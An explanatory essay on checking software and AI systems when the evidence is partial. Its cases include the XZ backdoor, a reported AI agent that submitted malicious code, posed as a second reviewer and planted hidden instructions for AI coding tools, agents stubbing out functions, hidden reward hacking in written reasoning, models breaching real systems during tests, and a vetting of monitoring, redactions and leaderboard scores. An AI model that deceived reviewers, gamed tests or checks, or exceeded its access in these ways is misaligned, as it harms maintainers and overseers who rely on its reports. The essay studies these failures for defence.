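Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor without reviewing a diff. He explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins to his test systems using a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool reporting errors. He traced the symptoms to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions.

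Someone could have read every diff in the public repository, which holds the project's source code and its history, and still not seen the whole attack. Part of the attack was in the repository, but in a form that reviewers wouldn't ordinarily read as code. Another part was only in the archives that the project released for others to build from. Freund told a reader that a program built directly from the repository wouldn't contain the working backdoor.

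The project also had no independent reviewer. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* describes how the attacker pressed the project's owner for the role of trusted maintainer, partly by arguing that the owner's slow updates were letting users down. The role allowed the attacker to write changes, accept them and publish releases. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several parties to review each module. That would have prevented the attacker from approving work alone, but the reviewers would also have needed to compare the release archive with the repository.

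Reproducible builds are a common proposal for this kind of problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Outsiders can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, which exposes anything someone inserted during the build. But as *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out, this doesn't help if the archive they start from is already compromised, because everyone would build the same backdoored program and the hashes would match.

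The remedy also has to cover the step from repository to archive. Hosting sites can automatically generate an archive that exactly matches the repository, but many C projects make their own, slightly different archives by hand. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* examined roughly 61 Debian packages and found that only 10 relied directly on the automatic archive. The paper suggests that projects create any modified archive with a public script, so that others can repeat that step too.

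Another defence is to let each stage of the build use only the files meant for that stage. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that this would have kept the backdoor out of the finished program. The defence works even if no reviewer spots anything, but somebody has to set the restrictions correctly, and a reviewer has to notice if a later change relaxes them.

Reviewers can also compare compiled programs. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-5 mini each summarised the differences between a clean version of the XZ library and the backdoored one, then judged whether the summaries described something malicious. GPT-5 correctly called the change malicious from both sets of summaries. GPT-5 mini called it harmless when it read its own summaries and malicious when it read GPT-5's. The verdict depended on which model selected and described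 the evidence, as well as on which model judged it. This is a single, famous case that the models may have seen in training.

### A malicious change from an AI agent

In July 2026 a reviewer found malicious code in the proposed change itself. An AI agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted the code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this was the most serious of the 10 runs, out of 122, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

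Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student. Demir had no responsibility for the project. He had failed to get an internship and was looking for software to work on to improve his résumé. When he posted a warning, the agent replied that the change was harmless, and a second account, apparently an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person.

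He had no way to see that both accounts belonged to the same agent. Agreement between two independent reviewers is good evidence, but here the second opinion came from the author of the change. Demir settled the matter by checking the code instead of weighing the opinions. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and had Anthropic's Claude help him assess it. The maintainer then rejected the change.

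The first warning also led Demir to look further. He found that the agent had left hidden instructions for AI coding tools in a discussion thread on another of the developer's projects. Anyone who had only rejected the proposed change would have missed them.

The agent changed its submission after Demir challenged it, so a later reader might have judged a different version from the one he had tested. Programmers can prevent this by approving one exact version. Git, which most projects use to record changes, identifies each version by a hash, and GitHub lets projects cancel approvals automatically when the author changes the code.

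AISI says that in several of the cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It later investigated why the agent behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of the test, the model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real, and frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer therefore can't rely on an agent's explanation of its own work to reveal problems in that work.

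### A million new lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the resulting diff added 1,009,272, more than ten times as many as all 535 of the AI-written changes that Microsoft merged into .NET. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that the work took 11 days and would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

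SmartBear advises reviewers to read no more than 500 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read Bun's new code, or roughly a year of full-time work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* by Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub's 2026 rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team. Reading all of it at that rate would take one person 1,600 hours, over twice the working time in that period.

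Sumner relied mainly on other copies of Claude to read the code. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others reviewed it, with instructions to assume that it was wrong and find out why. The reviewers saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, so the writer couldn't persuade them that the code was right, but they also lacked any context the reasoning contained. For translated files, the reviewers also checked the new version against the original.

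The writers still took shortcuts. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and they started adding suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

He read only part of the code himself. He watched the agents' output for problems, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared a lot of the Rust with the Zig, though he doesn't give a figure. So he mostly audited the reviewers, and he chose which parts of the program to read rather than sampling at random.

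The strongest evidence came from running the program. Bun already had a large collection of automated tests, written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platform versions of Bun. He reports that the agents hadn't deleted or skipped any tests, and he confirmed himself that the tests were running.

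People had written these tests before the rewrite began, so the agents couldn't choose easy ones. But the agents could see the tests and could have tailored their code to pass them. A test also covers only the situations its author thought of. In the library's program, a test with one overdue book would still pass after the faulty change. Only a test with two books, in the right order, would reveal the wrong fine.

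Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the program performed a necessary step inside an *assertion*, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always ran that step, but Rust left the whole line out of the version users received, so the program worked only in the version programmers use for testing. A reviewer comparing the two lines would have seen what looked like a faithful translation.

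Another regression came from a temporary number that the agents put in and never replaced. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Random reading would probably not have found these faults. Suppose each of the 19 came from a single line. Someone who read a random 1% of the new code, about 10,000 lines, would have had a 17% chance of reading at least one of the faulty lines, and might not have recognised the fault.

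By July, the rewrite had also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and Anthropic was using the new Bun in Claude Code, its coding tool. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. Testing continued after the merge. Programs that feed Bun unusual inputs had run its parsers, the parts that interpret text, 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes for people to review.

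Liu (2026) objected soon after the merge that a program nobody on the team has fully read is a black box to the people who maintain it, however many tests it passes. He expects this to make serious faults harder for them to track down. Sumner replies that the Rust follows the Zig so closely that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new. That is plausible for a translation, but it wouldn't apply to a million lines that did something new. The tests can't settle the disagreement because they check how the program behaves, not whether anyone understands it. Bodkin and colleagues' audits, which question staff about randomly chosen pieces of work, would test that understanding more directly.

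### Checking more than the changed lines

*Static analysis* programs examine code without running it. They can cover every line and rule out whole classes of mistakes, but only those that somebody has defined precisely. The Rust compiler does some of this analysis and rejects many memory errors. It can't guarantee memory safety in lines that the programmer marks "unsafe", which make up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. A person could read those in about 54 hours. She would know from the marks where to look for memory errors, but not for other faults. An analyser would probably accept the change to the library's program, since the new function still returns a list of books. To reject it, the analyser would need a rule that the oldest loan comes first, just as Lean needs an exact statement of a theorem before it can check the proof.

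A reviewer can also choose what else to open, which gives the author less control over the evidence she sees. She would find the library's second file this way. AI reviewers have done this too since October 2025. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) describes a reviewer that collects related code from across a project and combines its own reading with static analysis. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* adds that the reviewer reads linked discussions and earlier changes, which helps it notice code that looks reasonable by itself but doesn't do what the project needs.

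Opening more files helps most when the relevant code is in the same project and something in the diff points to it, such as a function name. Reading more of the XZ repository wouldn't have revealed the part of the backdoor that was only in the release archives. Opening more files also exposes an AI reviewer to more text written by strangers. The hidden instructions that Demir found were in a discussion thread, where an AI tool might well look for context, so the tool has to treat what it reads there as evidence and never obey instructions in it.

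## Partial evidence about deployed AI systems

People who oversee AI systems often have to rely on a record that the system or its developer has shaped, such as a model's account of its own reasoning, a redacted safety report or the one test score that a company chose to announce. In code review, by contrast, the person who wrote a change can't remove lines from the diff.

### Reasoning that left out the shortcuts

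Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in training without really doing the task. A model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test lists and prints stored answers. The model often describes the trick openly in its reasoning.

Google accidentally penalised this openness in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts took the model's written reasoning into account, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share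 of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%. Hacking overall had risen by a quarter, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

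For example, suppose a program that passes its tests earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 0.8 points if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. A shortcut always passes, so it earns 0.2 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't. The penalty makes an open shortcut score lower than an honest attempt, but a silent shortcut still scores highest. Even if the grader caught and penalized half of the silent shortcuts by reading the program, silent shortcuts would still earn 0.6 points on average. The grader would have to catch more than three quarters of them for honest attempts to score higher.

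The model doesn't have to plan any of this. Training strengthens whatever scored well, and reasoning that happened to omit the shortcut scored better.

This was a single small run, which Google analysed afterwards instead of designing as an experiment, and it wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation for the drop in mentions. But hacking often becomes more common during training anyway, so the penalty may not have caused the 26% rise. The share of silent hacks could also be an underestimate, because Google could count only those that left recognisable signs in the solution. The reasoning was still useful at the end of the run, when it mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks Google identified.

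A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't specifically penalise what it says there. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models. Some of the experiments used a *KL penalty*, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so writing about it would have increased the penalty.

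In Google's run, the model finished its reasoning before the grader read it, which resembles commitment, but training repeats the exercise many times and each penalty affects what the model writes next. A dishonest prover would have the same advantage if it could submit proof after proof and learn from each rejection. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find tests that are easy to cheat, and then fix them.

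### What Anthropic showed METR and the public

Like Google, Anthropic has disclosed that it graded reasoning. The disclosure appears in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises it as exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

The report argues that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. It covers models up to 15 July. Part of the argument is that a model attempting serious harm inside the company would probably be caught, because automated systems review records of what models do. The public version describes this monitoring, how it was tested and its main limitations.

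METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the private version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to believe that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

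So a member of the public who took the published evidence literally would have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. METR's evidence was also partial and selected by Anthropic, because the October review relied solely on Anthropic's private report.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions. But the power to veto a review makes silence hard to interpret. If METR had published nothing, outsiders couldn't have known whether Anthropic had blocked a critical review or METR had just been busy. The used-car sellers with bad inspection reports benefited from the same uncertainty.

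METR had better terms for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and a table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

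Evidence about faster research may be valuable to competitors whether it is reassuring or alarming. That is a plausible reason to redact it, so readers can't assume the worst about every redaction. They at least know that something is missing and that an outsider has seen it, though they have to trust METR's summary.

One comparison between the two versions has become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up of more than 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was compatible with that figure,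 but also with 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference mattered because the July models were close to Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

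Preparing evidence for an outsider can also show a developer what it has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. It found three cases where a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

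Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have uncovered the fourth case, because it wasn't among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious, but Claude would not have seen any case that the initial scan failed to flag.

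These admissions can make a developer look better or worse, depending on what the reader expected. Mowshowitz became moderately more positive about Anthropic after reading the risk report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. He adds that this assumes Anthropic hasn't left out the worst mistakes. He also asks how sure the company can be that its monitoring would detect a serious problem, given that Anthropic found the internet access only in a later review.

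In the October review, the immediate consequence of a bad finding for Anthropic was public criticism, and Anthropic could have used its veto to prevent even that. However, its private text gave METR a fixed version to compare with the public one. Without access to that text, METR couldn't have found out that the withheld examples were less reassuring.

### The best of 27 private tests

Companies also choose which test results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It uses the votes to give each model a score. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the time.

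In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased versions on the site and keep the scores private. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Readers of the ranking didn't know how many versions each published score was chosen from, so they couldn't correct for the selection as the teacher does in Di Tillio and colleagues' exam example.

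Some of the advantage is luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes against opponents of the same strength. Chance alone then gives the scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of the 27 will score about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

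The rest of the advantage comes from real differences between versions. A company that tries 27 versions and releases the one people like best has a better product, at least by the standards of people who vote on the site. LMArena, which runs the ranking, made roughly this defence. It said it had announced private testing in March 2024, any developer could submit models, and it published scores only for models that developers released. It also objected to the paper's simulations of how much a company could gain, because they assumed the best version's high score couldn't reflect real quality.

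New votes can separate the two effects. If the winning version was just lucky, its score will fall by about 13 points when new users vote on it, but a version that is actually better will keep its lead. After the criticism, LMArena proposed that if a developer had tested ten or more versions at once, the score would be labeled provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The new votes remove the effect of luck, but the developer still benefits from having had 27 chances to learn what voters like.

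Access to voters' questions may also help. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's site, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30%. When the team trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the related test uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

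The numbers of private tests are also uncertain, because the team identified many anonymous models by asking them who had made them, and models sometimes get this wrong. Armand Joulin of Google DeepMind said that Google had submitted only one version of its Gemma 3 model for private testing, and Sara Hooker, one of the paper's senior authors, promised a correction. Several of the authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking. This gave them a motive to criticise the ranking, but also first-hand experience of how it worked.

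A reader who sees only a model's name and score may also attach the score to the wrong version of the model. When Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, it noted that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules.

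A poor score in a private test did a company almost no harm, because nobody else had to see it. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of abandoned versions, and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. If companies had to publish every score, one that tested 27 versions would also have to explain the 26 lower scores.

### Rerunning random pieces of a computation

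If a company tests one version of a model and sells another, its customers may not notice. A company that rents out access to a model could also secretly run a cheaper version to save money. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would face a harder form of the same problem, because they would have to check what was happening in each other's data centres. In all these cases, the checker can make the company commit to a record of its computing, and the checker can then rerun a few randomly chosen pieces of it.

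Yonadav Shavit described how this might work for training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training gradually adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In his proposal, AI chips occasionally store a hash of the weights they are working on. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors later select some chips and ask the developer to account for the stored hashes. They test this account by starting from one saved copy, repeating the training described in the transcript and checking whether they arrive at the next copy.

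Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 50 of them to conceal forbidden training data. As in the audit of payments, inspectors who check 59 random segments have a 95% chance of including a false one. Rerunning those segments takes about 6% of the original run's computing power, so if the computing for training cost $100 million, the check would cost about $6 million. If the developer had falsified only one segment, the same check would find it only 6% of the time.

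Comparing the results is hard because an honest rerun may not produce exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips add them in different orders. If inspectors require an exact match, honest developers will fail, but if they allow small differences, a dishonest developer may be able to hide changes within the allowance, as a debater can hide information in slightly shifted estimates.

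One solution, used in *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025), is to control the order of the arithmetic so that different kinds of chips produce identical results. A customer gives the same job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee uses their hashes to find the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and reruns only that operation. This is the same debate by halving used to catch the treasurer, with the companies as debaters. It works as long as at least one company is honest, but the customer has to pay for the whole job at least twice.

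Checking a model's answers takes less computation than checking its training. A model normally produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can process all its tokens together. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) has the company commit to a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker can verify the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the model produced the answer. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, instructions or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

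The simplest method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a company's answer with a checker's rerun, without using a fingerprint. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but if the company uses an agreed random seed, an honest answer has to match the rerun almost exactly. This method could distinguish a full-precision model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A second method, which uses fingerprints, needed only two tokens.

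Now suppose a company uses the compressed model for 1% of its answers. As in the election audit with 1% of the records false, a checker needs 299 random answers for a 95% chance of picking at least one that came from the compressed model. But if each check wrongly fails one honest answer in 1,000, an honest company would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 299 checks. She should therefore examine more tokens from the suspicious answer or draw more answers before penalising anyone.

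The checker has to pick the answers from real traffic, after the company has committed to them. If she sends test questions that the company can recognise, it can run the full model for those and the cheap one for everybody else, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly in the laboratory. For a commercial customer, a confirmed mismatch might lead to a refund or a cancelled contract. Between governments, it could end an agreement, so inspectors would need especially strong evidence that rounding hadn't caused the mismatch.

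Rerunning a transcript also can't reveal training that isn't in any transcript. Shavit therefore wanted governments to track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a secret data centre. Because developers would be reluctant to hand over their weights and data, he suggested running the checks on computers that both sides trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose adding separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, interviews and whistleblower protections in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They warn that many of these technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested.
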